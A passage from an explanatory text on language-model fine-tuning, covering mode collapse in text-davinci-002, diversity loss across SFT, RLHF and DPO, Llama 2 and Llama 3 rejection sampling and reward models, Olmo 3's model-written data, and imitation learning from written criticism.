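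Janus gave up that explanation after asking text-davinci-002 for stories in the style of the web forum 4chan, told by a lawyer whom Google's LaMDA had hired. The narrator kept walking out soon after the story began, and the fine-tuning data probably contained few such stories. But a later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), gave davinci a similar prompt, and the narrator or his companion left early in six of ten completions. The post used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, so the result only shows that leaving was already a likely way for the story to continue.

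The random numbers are harder to explain by filtering. If reviewers accept every integer between 0 and 100 equally often, $a(x,y)$ is a constant $c$, and

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,c}{c\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)} = \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

The filter removes samples without changing their proportions, however many times the developer repeats it.

Reviewers might prefer 63 to 50 because it looks more random, but they are very unlikely to prefer it strongly enough for a single round of filtering to give it a probability of 36%. If 100 numbers started out equally likely, reviewers would have to accept 63 about 56 times as often as the others to raise its odds from 1:99 to 36:64.

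Reviewers may also prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research showing that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even among equally correct ones. Filtering would then strengthen the base model's existing preferences. This could help a stock phrase spread, but it would also have made davinci's favourite number, 42, the favourite of text-davinci-002. Janus found that text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers was mostly unrelated to davinci's.

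The same calculation shows why reinforcement learning isn't an obvious explanation either. Its ideal result, when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $r = \log a$ and $\beta = 1/n$, this is the same distribution as $n$ rounds of filtering. Equal rewards would also leave the random numbers as they were. So the favourite numbers probably came from something that both formulas leave out.

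### Few examples and earlier models

The formulas assume unlimited data. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has asked what a labeler should write when the prompt is "give me a random number between 1 and 10". Any number in that range is fine, but a model trained many times on one number learns that it is the right answer.

Suppose that reviewers approve $n$ answers drawn from $K$ equally likely numbers, and that the model learns to copy their frequencies exactly. The average probability that two of its own answers match is then

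$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{1}{K}$$

With 100 numbers and ten approved answers, the chance that two of the model's answers match averages 10.9%, up from 1% for truly random choices. With one approved answer, it is 100%. If the developer then trains a second model on ten answers from the first, the average rises to 19.8%, and by the tenth model it is about 65%. No reviewer has preferred any number over another in this process, so chance determines which number becomes most common. This would explain why the numbers text-davinci-002 gave most often had so little to do with the base model's.

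This account has gaps. OpenAI hasn't released the FeedME data, which may contain no requests for random numbers. The model's favourite number also changed with the wording of the prompt, so it can't simply have memorised one answer. More likely, repeated training on few examples made it put too much probability on single answers in general, and small accidents then determined which number it favoured. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a similar effect on an unrelated test, where their SFT model divided its probability less evenly than GPT-3.

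The model may also have copied its habits from the earlier models that supplied its samples. Fine-tuning on model-written text can narrow a model's output even without filtering. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on its own documents, and the linguistic diversity of its output kept falling, which didn't happen when it was fine-tuned on documents written by people. Using several source models might have limited the damage, since *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that synthetic data from diverse sources helps to preserve the breadth of a fine-tuned model's output. But OpenAI's source models were probably closely related, and a mix of similar models adds less variety.

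If those source models were trained with RLHF, RLHF could still have caused the collapse, and SFT would only have copied it. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* argues against this, because text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF and doesn't collapse to 97 on Janus's prompt. This is weak evidence, since text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002 and can't have supplied its training samples, and the earlier models may have behaved differently.

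The same post suggests that FeedME lacked RLHF's penalty, which also limits how far the variety of the output can change. Ordinary SFT has no such term. Its absence could explain why the two models differed on Janus's prompt, although the post cautions that the mathematical limit may be too loose to matter in practice.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci is also an imperfect test of FeedME, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model, code-davinci-002. Janus found that code-davinci-002's random numbers were usually very similar to davinci's, so fine-tuning is the most likely cause of text-davinci-002's favourite numbers. The most plausible mechanisms are too few distinct examples and inheritance from earlier models, but the public evidence can't distinguish between them.

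### Models with and without reinforcement learning

The Conjecture post compared the entropy of the base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on four prompts for random numbers. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The models' ranking was not consistent across the prompts, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy.

A commenter who had generated a lot of poetry with these models disagreed strongly. They had spent hours asking for Japanese verse and got nothing usable from text-davinci-003, whose poems all sounded like greetings cards, while text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily. They suggested that entropy might not reflect this difference because a model can have many choices for each next word and still tell only one kind of story. As an example, they gave an anecdote Janus had heard from Paul Christiano, who used to work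 at OpenAI, about a model there that was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment and ended every story at a wedding party.

Scale had praised text-davinci-003's poetry because the model could rhyme on request, which text-davinci-002 mostly couldn't. The commenter complained that text-davinci-003 kept rhyming even after instructions not to. Both judgements can be right, because a strong tendency to rhyme suits people who ask for rhymes but annoys those who ask for something else.

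Repetition in stories doesn't simply separate models trained with reinforcement learning from those trained without it either. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) generated 4,374 stories with three OpenAI models, asking for narrators of different genders, ethnicities and levels of education. The models were davinci-instruct-beta, which had only supervised training; text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF; and gpt-3.5-turbo, a later chat model also trained with RLHF. Gpt-3.5-turbo was the most repetitive. It kept using names such as Amara and Rachel and seemed to ignore the requested narrator, but text-davinci-003 didn't show the same pattern. This is a rough measure, because Hamilton found the repetition by grouping stories with similar vocabulary and reading the groups.

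OpenAI's models differ in too many ways for any of these comparisons to isolate one training method. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their own models to summarise Reddit posts, all from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base. One had only SFT. Another added RLHF. The third system generated 16 summaries with the SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, without further training. Kirk and colleagues took 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured variety in three ways:

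- how many different words and short phrases the summaries used,
- how far apart they were in meaning, according to a model that represents each text as a list of numbers,
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted one another, and how rarely one implied another.

RLHF greatly reduced variety on the first two measures. The models didn't differ meaningfully on the third, which may be because it treats contradictions between outputs as variety, and two good summaries of the same post shouldn't contradict each other.

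They also compared summaries of different posts, to see whether a model wrote in the same way whatever it was summarising. RLHF reduced variety here too, but by much less. On the first two measures, picking the best of 16 summaries gave at least as much variety as SFT. So selecting good responses doesn't by itself make a model's responses to different prompts more alike. However, text-davinci-002 was trained on selected responses, and no model in this experiment was.

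When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty in RLHF, the summaries of each post became worse and less varied, although the Conjecture post had suggested that the penalty might protect variety. In early tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful differences in variety between the models. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers.

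Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but left out the base model, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Researchers have to measure variety at every stage to find that out.

### Which stage loses the variety

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024), a study from the research group EleutherAI, examined a series of models in a controlled set-up. It separately measured how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token and how much its complete responses differ from one another. SFT and reward-based training affected these two measures differently.

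A model can have low diversity by one measure and high diversity by the other. For example, it might choose freely among twenty names for a story's hero and then be nearly certain of every later word. Its token-level diversity would be low, but it could still write twenty different stories. The wedding-party model might instead have high token-level diversity but write similar stories. Janus's single-token figures therefore don't show how varied a model's stories are, and counting different stories doesn't show whether its probabilities are reasonable.

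Later studies trace the loss of diversity to different training stages. In *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), the open models OLMo and OLMo 2 wrote stories from short prompts, and DPO reduced diversity the most. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) finds an early loss of diversity during SFT on reasoning problems. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in several, because they settled on a single line of reasoning. Later reinforcement learning didn't restore the lost ability.

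Both scores are averages over many problems, so one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. It scores 50% with one attempt per problem and almost 100% with ten. If training makes it solve the first problem every time and the second only 10% of the time, its single-attempt score rises to 55%. With ten attempts, it now solves the second problem 65% of the time, so its ten-attempt score falls to about 83%.

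The training data may explain much of the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through training and measured them on 15 tasks. The version that learned from another model's written-out reasoning lost most of its diversity of meaning during SFT. DPO had a larger effect on the version that trained on a broad mix of data. The reasoning model's final answers were no more varied when it was prevented from writing out its reasoning, so the narrowing wasn't just a result of how it generated them.

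These results make it unlikely that any one method is always responsible for reduced variety. They also help explain text-davinci-002, since SFT on narrow data can greatly reduce variety without reinforcement learning.

### Keeping variety during fine-tuning

Skobelev and colleagues argue that SFT does not inherently narrow a model's range of responses. They measure how often two responses to the same prompt match, or how similar they are, and divide the model's figure by the figure for the people it should imitate. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the data.

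For an exact match between next tokens, let $p$ hold the true probabilities and $q$ the probabilities that the model learns, and let $b$ be the average error, $\mathbb{E}[q] - p$. The expected difference in matching is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i q_i^2\right] - \sum_i p_i^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(q_i)}_{\ge 0} + \underbrace{\sum_i b_i^2}_{\ge 0} + 2\sum_i p_i b_i$$

The first term comes from random variation in which examples the developer collected, and it always makes the model look more repetitive. It accounts for the whole rise from 1% to 10.9% in the example with ten random numbers. The last term can be positive or negative, so a model that starts out too varied may stay that way. All three terms shrink to zero as the model approaches the true distribution.

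They tested this by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, their ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1.

So more data can fix a lack of variety if it has the variety the developer wants. FeedME's data had been filtered and came largely from other models. More of it would have reduced the chance effects of a small sample, but it would also have brought text-davinci-002 closer to the responses that those models wrote and reviewers gave full marks.

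Other recent methods change the loss. Skobelev and colleagues mention three: GEM (2025), which adds a reward for entropy, SED-SFT (2026), which encourages diversity selectively, and TOFU (2026), which uses a form of focal loss. A focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, so training does less to raise a probability from 95% to 99.9%. These changes can make a model less certain, but they can't restore kinds of answers that the filter removed.

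A commenter on Janus's post proposed preserving the disagreement between reviewers by including each reviewer's ID in the input, much as SteerLM does with ratings. If 100 reviewers each supply a random number, the model can learn that a reviewer's ID does little to predict the answer. A request labelled with reviewer 101, who doesn't exist, should then produce a fairly even spread of numbers. But this would require several people's answers to the same kind of prompt, and InstructGPT's SFT data had only one demonstration for each prompt.

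## From writing responses to selecting them in Llama 2 and Llama 3

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on a sample only if a person had given it full marks. Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of its Llama 2 base models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how reviewers first wrote demonstrations and then mainly compared samples. Meta used a reward model trained on these comparisons to select responses for later rounds of fine-tuning.

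### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

Meta's Llama 2 team started SFT with public instruction data, but found that much of the third-party data lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. Results improved notably when they set aside millions of these examples and used a few thousand from people hired through vendors instead. The team stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations. LIMA had already suggested that a small set of good examples could be enough, and it used even fewer. But Meta changed the source, the quality and the kind of request at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

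Meta's reviewers wrote both the prompt and the response. One asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each, and wrote it in rhyme. Another asked for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, then wrote a refusal that recommended constructive feedback. InstructGPT's reviewers had put helpfulness first, but Meta told its reviewers to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response. The roast example shows a drawback of that rule, since the person asking probably wanted a joke.

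Candidates for the job had to pass four tests, which covered grammar and writing, sensitive topics, grading other people's responses, and writing responses to at least six of 18 prompts. On the grading test, they had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Content managers then read the demonstrations, fixed small mistakes and rejected those that needed major changes. Even so, data from different vendors could produce models of markedly different quality.

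Training took two epochs, compared with InstructGPT's 16, and each update used 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens. To fill each sequence, the team joined prompts and responses with a special token between them, and excluded the prompts from the loss. The learning rate, or step size, started at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and fell along a cosine curve. Weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, was 0.1.

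### The check of 180 examples

To check the quality of the data, Touvron and colleagues compared human responses with the SFT model's samples on 180 examples. To their surprise, the samples were often as good as the human responses. They concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing responses than writing them.

They didn't quantify "often", and 180 examples can't cover many unusual requests. But they saw a similar result in their safety work. After a few thousand safety demonstrations, the model often wrote more detailed safe responses than an average reviewer did, so the team stopped collecting demonstrations there too.

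The Llama 2 paper argues that people differ a lot as writers, and that a model trained on their responses learns to imitate the careless ones along with the good ones. The skill of the best writers also limits the quality of the model's responses. People are more consistent when they compare two responses, and they can recognise a good response that they couldn't have written.

This is plausible, but recognising a good answer can also take knowledge. The crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study gave high ratings to confident answers that were wrong. When three of Meta's raters judged the helpfulness of two models' responses, their agreement ranged from only 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest when the models were about equally good, so comparisons may become less reliable as the samples improve.

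### Rejection sampling, step by step

Rejection sampling turns comparisons into examples for SFT:

1. A reviewer writes a prompt and reads two samples from different versions of the model. The reviewer picks one and marks it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better.
2. Meta trains a reward model to give the preferred sample a higher score.
3. For each prompt, the latest language model generates several samples.
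4. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps only the highest.
5. Meta fine-tunes the language model on that sample as though a person had written it.
6. Reviewers compare samples from the new model, and the cycle starts again.

People write the prompts and compare the responses. From the second step to the fifth, the reward model replaces the human reviewer, so the language model can train on a response that nobody has read. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than fifty for every demonstration.

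For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the reward model's loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $m$ is a margin that grows with the strength of the reviewer's preference. Suppose the preferred response scores one point higher. Without a margin the loss is 0.31, but with a margin of 1 it is 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because instructions for making a bomb might score well on the first and terribly on the second.

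If the reward model always ranks responses correctly, drawing more samples raises the chance that the selected one is excellent. When one sample in ten is excellent, the chance of finding at least one among $K$ samples is $1 - 0.9^K$, which is 65% for ten samples and 96% for thirty. The language model can then train mostly on responses as good as its best tenth.

Meta called its five versions of Llama 2-Chat RLHF-V1 to V5, but the earlier ones used only rejection sampling, whose last step is ordinary SFT. Meta later added PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The name "RLHF" could mislead readers, as "InstructGPT" had.

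Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of them. A model trained on its own samples learns from responses it was already likely to give, but a smaller model trained on a larger model's samples may have to imitate facts it never learned, as in the example of the little-known town hall.

Meta also used selected samples to teach the model a way of responding that nobody had demonstrated. It put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a dangerous prompt, generated a response, and then fine-tuned the model to give that response without the line. Reviewers had labelled the prompts by type of risk, so Meta could also supply a suitable template for the answer. The added line could make an already good response vague, so Meta kept the new version only if the safety reward model scored it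 higher than the original.

Adding safety data made the model refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### Six rounds of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta repeated the cycle six times for Llama 3. Each round used new comparisons and new SFT data, and ended with DPO. After choosing a response, a reviewer could now improve it by editing the text or telling the model what to change. The reward model learned to rank the edited version above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one.

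For each prompt, Meta usually drew 10 to 30 samples from its best model so far, or from a version specialised in the relevant skill. In later rounds it also gave the model instructions about tone, style and formatting while it generated the samples. The comparisons and the resulting SFT data covered the same subjects in quite different proportions:

| Subject | Share of human comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
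|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% |
| Code | 6.93% | 14.89% |
| Other languages | 5.19% | 3.01% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.14% |
| Long documents | not listed | 0.11% |

Code and reasoning make up a much larger share of the SFT data than of the comparisons. One likely reason is that a program can check many of these answers without a reviewer. Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. For about a million of them, it ran the model's solutions against tests, returned any errors to the model, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction.

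These checks were necessary for the largest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, because training it on its own unchecked code didn't help and could make it worse. The tests added information that the model's own samples lacked. The smaller models did improve when they trained on a larger model's output.

People still directly helped teach the model to use tools such as a search engine. Reviewers compared pairs of individual messages and edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Meta skipped rejection sampling here because it didn't improve the results.

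Meta also trained Llama 3 to refuse questions about unfamiliar facts, a remedy suggested by research on hallucination. It used Llama 3 to write questions about passages from the pretraining data, sample several answers to each question, and check those answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta generated a refusal as the training response. Reviewers therefore didn't have to guess which questions the model could answer, though errors in the automatic checking could still teach it to refuse some of them.

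*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes most of the training data as model-generated and mentions only small amounts of human-curated data. In its breakdown of the data for languages other than English, human annotations, mostly prompts, made up 2.4%. Existing language tasks supplied 44.2%, translated reasoning problems 34.6%, and rejection sampling 18.8%.

### When the reward model's mistakes become examples

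Meta tested Llama 2's reward models on comparisons it had kept out of training. The table shows how often each one agreed with the reviewer on its own subject, where guessing would give 50%:

| Reviewer's preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
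| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Touvron and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy matters most when responses clearly differ. A wrong choice between two nearly equal responses does little harm. But consistent mistakes can do much more harm than occasional ones, because rejection sampling selects high-scoring responses whether or not the scores are accurate.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples can find rare excellent responses, but it can also find rare flaws that the reward model scores highly. Suppose that 5% of samples contain such a flaw, for example false confidence, and that these samples always score highest. With 20 samples per prompt, the chance that at least one has the flaw is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, so nearly two thirds of the new training examples would have it. Drawing 30 samples would raise this to 79%.

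In the early rounds, Llama 3's fine-tuning data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. The reward model may not have caused this, since the sampled responses could already have contained them, but selecting responses with it hadn't removed them. Meta wrote rules to delete or change such examples and limited the share that used phrases such as "I'm sorry".

Meta also had Llama 3 rate the examples, and its ratings often differed from the reward model's. Meta kept an example if either model rated it highly. This rule found more of the good examples in Meta's tests, but one model's mistaken high rating was enough to keep a bad example.

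Meta's main defence was to keep collecting human comparisons, which it did every week for Llama 2, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the language model starts producing unfamiliar kinds of text. It also trained the reward models starting from versions of the chat model, so that they would have the same knowledge and be less likely to reward invented facts. For Llama 3, it discarded comparisons in which the reviewer had only a weak preference.

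To check whether Llama 2 was improving only according to its own reward models, the team also scored it with a reward model trained on public data, and the two sets of scores hadn't diverged. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than it had under Meta's own reward models. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, people preferred Llama 2-Chat in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, so it won only slightly more often than it lost. The automatic scores were useful for comparing versions during development, but they probably rated the model higher than people did.

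### How Llama 2 lost its rhymes

For the first three versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta selected samples only from the previous version. The third version was worse than the earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The problem went away when Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta noticed the problem by reading poems and published no figures, but the success of the fix is reasonable evidence that the narrow source of samples caused the problem.

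A response type can disappear this way even if the reward model scores it highly. If 2% of a model's samples are of that type, a set of ten has an 18% chance of including one. If the next model's share is only 0.2%, the chance falls to 2%, and most prompts then have no response of that type to select. Including samples from older models brings the type back into the data, regardless of what the latest model writes.

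Filtering for quality can also remove hard requests. For Llama 3's coding data, earlier versions of the model scored each response, which could earn one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only those with both. Benchmark results fell because the filter removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta then had the responses to some of these prompts revised until they passed. It also scored examples for difficulty and removed near-duplicates, which kept common, easy requests from making up too much of the data.

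Touvron and colleagues gave successive versions of Llama 2-Chat ten creative and ten factual prompts and measured how many words and phrases 25 responses to each prompt had in common. As training went on, responses to factual prompts became more alike, even at higher temperatures, while responses to creative prompts kept more of their variety, which is what most users would want.

### Reviewers who use chatbots

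People who are paid to write have an incentive to use a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier task in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarised abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

Summarising is an unusually easy task to give a chatbot, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn that the estimate may not apply to other work. They didn't study Meta's reviewers, who had to pass tests and have their work approved. But those checks were for correct grammar, relevance and compliance with instructions, so a good chatbot response could pass them. If some reviewers had used chatbots, part of the 180-example check would have compared one model's writing with another's.

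OpenAssistant's moderators looked for phrases typical of chatbots, and keystroke records can expose pasted text. Neither method helps much with comparisons, since a reviewer who asks a chatbot which response is better still only clicks a button. The harm would also be harder to see, because developers pay for comparisons to get a judgement that doesn't come from a model. Meta officially allowed some use of models for Llama 3, when it let reviewers improve a response by giving the model instructions, though a person still decided what needed to change.

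### Who writes the data now

Recent training data that outsiders can inspect contains little writing by hired reviewers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

The SFT data for Think has about 2.3 million examples, and models wrote nearly all the responses. It includes some 6,800 prompts that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant three years earlier, but another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote new responses to replace the volunteers' answers.

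Instruct's SFT data has 2,152,112 prompts. OpenAssistant supplied 7,132 of them, or 0.3%, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, supplied 302,406, or 14%. The developers replaced existing responses from older models such as GPT-3.5 with responses from GPT-4.1. Models also generated the 200,000 simulated conversations that teach tool use, including the user's side. Public collections such as FLAN contribute some text and labels that people produced for other purposes, so the human share isn't zero. These counts don't give the exact share of human-written responses, because they only show where the prompts came from.

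Programs and models also do most of the checking. For Think, the developers ran code against tests GPT-4.1 had written and used separate programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions. They also had to remove traces of the models that wrote the responses, including mentions of other developers, excessive Chinese characters and Chinese political values in the reasoning.

Developers can also produce the comparisons without human reviewers. For many of its preference pairs, *Olmo 3* takes the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's is better. It uses GPT-4.1 to judge other pairs. The developers found that such methods often favour long responses and had to correct for it. ChatGPT's human trainers also preferred long responses, so replacing people with models didn't remove this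 bias.

More SFT on the larger model's reasoning made Olmo 3 Think worse, but the same responses improved it when DPO contrasted them with much weaker ones.

People still make decisions about whole datasets and models. Olmo 3's developers added one source of data at a time to a base of 100,000 examples to see which benchmarks improved. They also put their own informal questions to the candidate models before choosing one. Developers who work this way may never read most of the responses in a dataset.

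Olmo 3's data shows that a developer can now build a capable conversational model with very few newly written demonstrations. Olmo 3 still depends on earlier human feedback, because the models that wrote the responses in its data had learned from people's demonstrations and preferences. It is only one project, and commercial developers may buy more human writing, especially from specialists such as the clinicians who worked with OpenAI.

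## Written criticism turned into training examples

Rejection sampling, as Meta used it for Llama 2 and Llama 3, can only pick from responses that a model has already written. A reviewer's written criticism of a sample can lead the model to a response that was not among the samples. Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) turns such criticism into SFT data. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) set out the general method in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* and tested it on summaries and short programs.

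### From a criticism to a training pair

ILF has five steps:

1. A model generates a sample for a prompt.
2. A reviewer writes what is wrong with the sample.
3. A second model, the reviser, reads the prompt, the sample and the criticism, and writes several new versions.
4. A program picks the best version. For code, it runs tests. For summaries, it asks a language model whether each version incorporates the feedback and takes the one with the highest probability of "Yes".
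5. SFT trains a model on the prompt and the chosen version, without the first sample or the criticism.

Here is an invented conversational example. Someone has two minutes to speak at their aunt's funeral and asks how to begin. The model responds with four paragraphs on the purpose of eulogies. The reviewer writes, "They asked how to begin. Give them a first line they could say, and drop the background." The reviser then produces three versions:

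| Revision | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| A shorter explanation of what eulogies are for | 0.2 |
| "You could begin with something she always did, such as 'Nobody left my aunt's house hungry.' Then tell one story about it." | 0.9 |
| A complete two-minute speech full of invented memories | 0.6 |

The program picks the second response and pairs it with the original request to form a training example. The loss is the same as if a person had written the response as a demonstration. The model has to learn to offer a usable first line straight away, because no reviewer will be there to ask for one. If the change spreads to similar prompts, the model may also offer a first line when someone requests help with a wedding toast. SteerLM, by contrast, needs ratings in its input each time someone uses it.

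### The ideal model that ILF tries to approach

Chen and colleagues justify the method by describing an ideal model that gives better responses more often:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x, y)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the ideal model favours quality. Training should bring the real model $\pi_\theta$ close to this target, which means minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

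$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the real model assigns little probability to responses that the ideal model often produces. Training can change only $\pi_\theta$, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to minimising $-\sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the average SFT loss on responses from the ideal model.

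Nobody has the ideal model's responses. ILF therefore draws from a substitute distribution $q$, the revisions that come out of the first three steps, and corrects for the difference with a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

To compute $q$, the researchers would have to sum over every sample the model might have written and every criticism a person might have made of it. They instead assume that $q$ is about the same for all the revisions, on the grounds that human feedback is of high quality. The weights then depend only on $\exp(\beta R)$. With the three scores in the funeral example and $\beta = 5$, the revisions would get 2%, 80% and 18% of the weight. As $\beta$ grows, the best revision's share approaches 100%, and the loss approaches the ordinary SFT loss on that revision.

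The derivation is useful because it explains how criticism can fit into SFT, but it assumes a lot. A reviser may write one kind of revision far more often than another. Chen and colleagues also say the method lets a model learn a diverse set of good outputs, but an infinite $\beta$ describes an ideal model that only gives its top-scoring response. The result also depends on $R$ measuring quality, but for summaries the program only uses a language model's rating of whether the revision followed the criticism.

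### Five thousand criticisms of summaries

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested ILF on summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from text-davinci-001, an earlier FeedME model. Reviewers hired through Surge AI described the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries. For every post, they also compared two other summaries from the model and wrote one themselves, so the researchers could test three forms of feedback on the same posts. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000.

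Text-davinci-001 also served as the reviser and wrote five new versions per criticism. OpenAI didn't let customers fine-tune that model, so the researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 instead. Judges then compared each system's summaries of 698 other posts with summaries written by people:

| System | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, without further training | 22.5% |
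| GPT-3 fine-tuned on text-davinci-001's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the reviewers' own summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the selected revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| The ILF model, best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

ILF's lead over demonstrations is 2.4 points, and each of the two figures has a standard error of 1.7, so the lead alone could be chance. ILF also led with 100 and 1,000 examples, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. ILF beat text-davinci-001 by 8.8 points, but GPT-3 trained on the first summaries, without the criticism, also beat it by 4.8 points.

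The last row comes from a separate evaluation, in which a reward model trained on the reviewers' comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries. The same reward model also beat every fine-tuned model when it picked from text-davinci-001's summaries, without using criticism. On this test, comparisons alone therefore did better than criticism alone, but they required generating 64 summaries for every one delivered. Combining the two did best, which suggests that they supply different information.

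GPT-3 learned at least as well from revisions as from the reviewers' own summaries, which is odd because judges generally rated the reviewers' summaries higher. Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-3 could predict the revisions more easily and suggest that it learned to imitate them better. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on revisions also moved GPT-3 further from its original behaviour than training on the reviewers' summaries did, and Scheurer and colleagues had expected the reverse.

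The group's first version of the method, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), produced roughly human-level summaries with only 100 criticisms. In the larger study, GPT-3 trained with 100 criticisms did worse than text-davinci-001. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the results differed because of the kind of criticism used. In the first study, the researchers wrote the criticism themselves and often stated what the new summary should include, which is close to writing a demonstration.

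### From 22% to 36% on a code benchmark

For the code experiment, Chen and colleagues used Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 beginner programming tasks, each with tests. They started from CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, and had it attempt each task 30 times. All 30 attempts failed on 321 of the tasks.

Reviewers picked one failed program per task that looked easy to repair. They wrote what was wrong and how to fix it, then made the repair with as few changes as possible. One task was to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but the program had added the three lowest numbers of any sign. The reviewer wrote that the program needed to disregard negatives and 0. Each criticism and repair together took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

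The researchers trained a second copy of CodeGen on 44 of these human repairs to make a reviser. They gave it criticisms for 128 other tasks, and for 78 of them it wrote at least one program that passed. Those 78 programs became the SFT data. The table shows how often the resulting model solved 100 further tasks, with one attempt and with ten, next to models fine-tuned on other data:

| Fine-tuning data | One attempt | Ten attempts |
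|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Criticism and revisions by text-davinci-002 (two worked examples in its prompt) | 25% | 59% |
| Reviewers' repairs | 33% | 68% |
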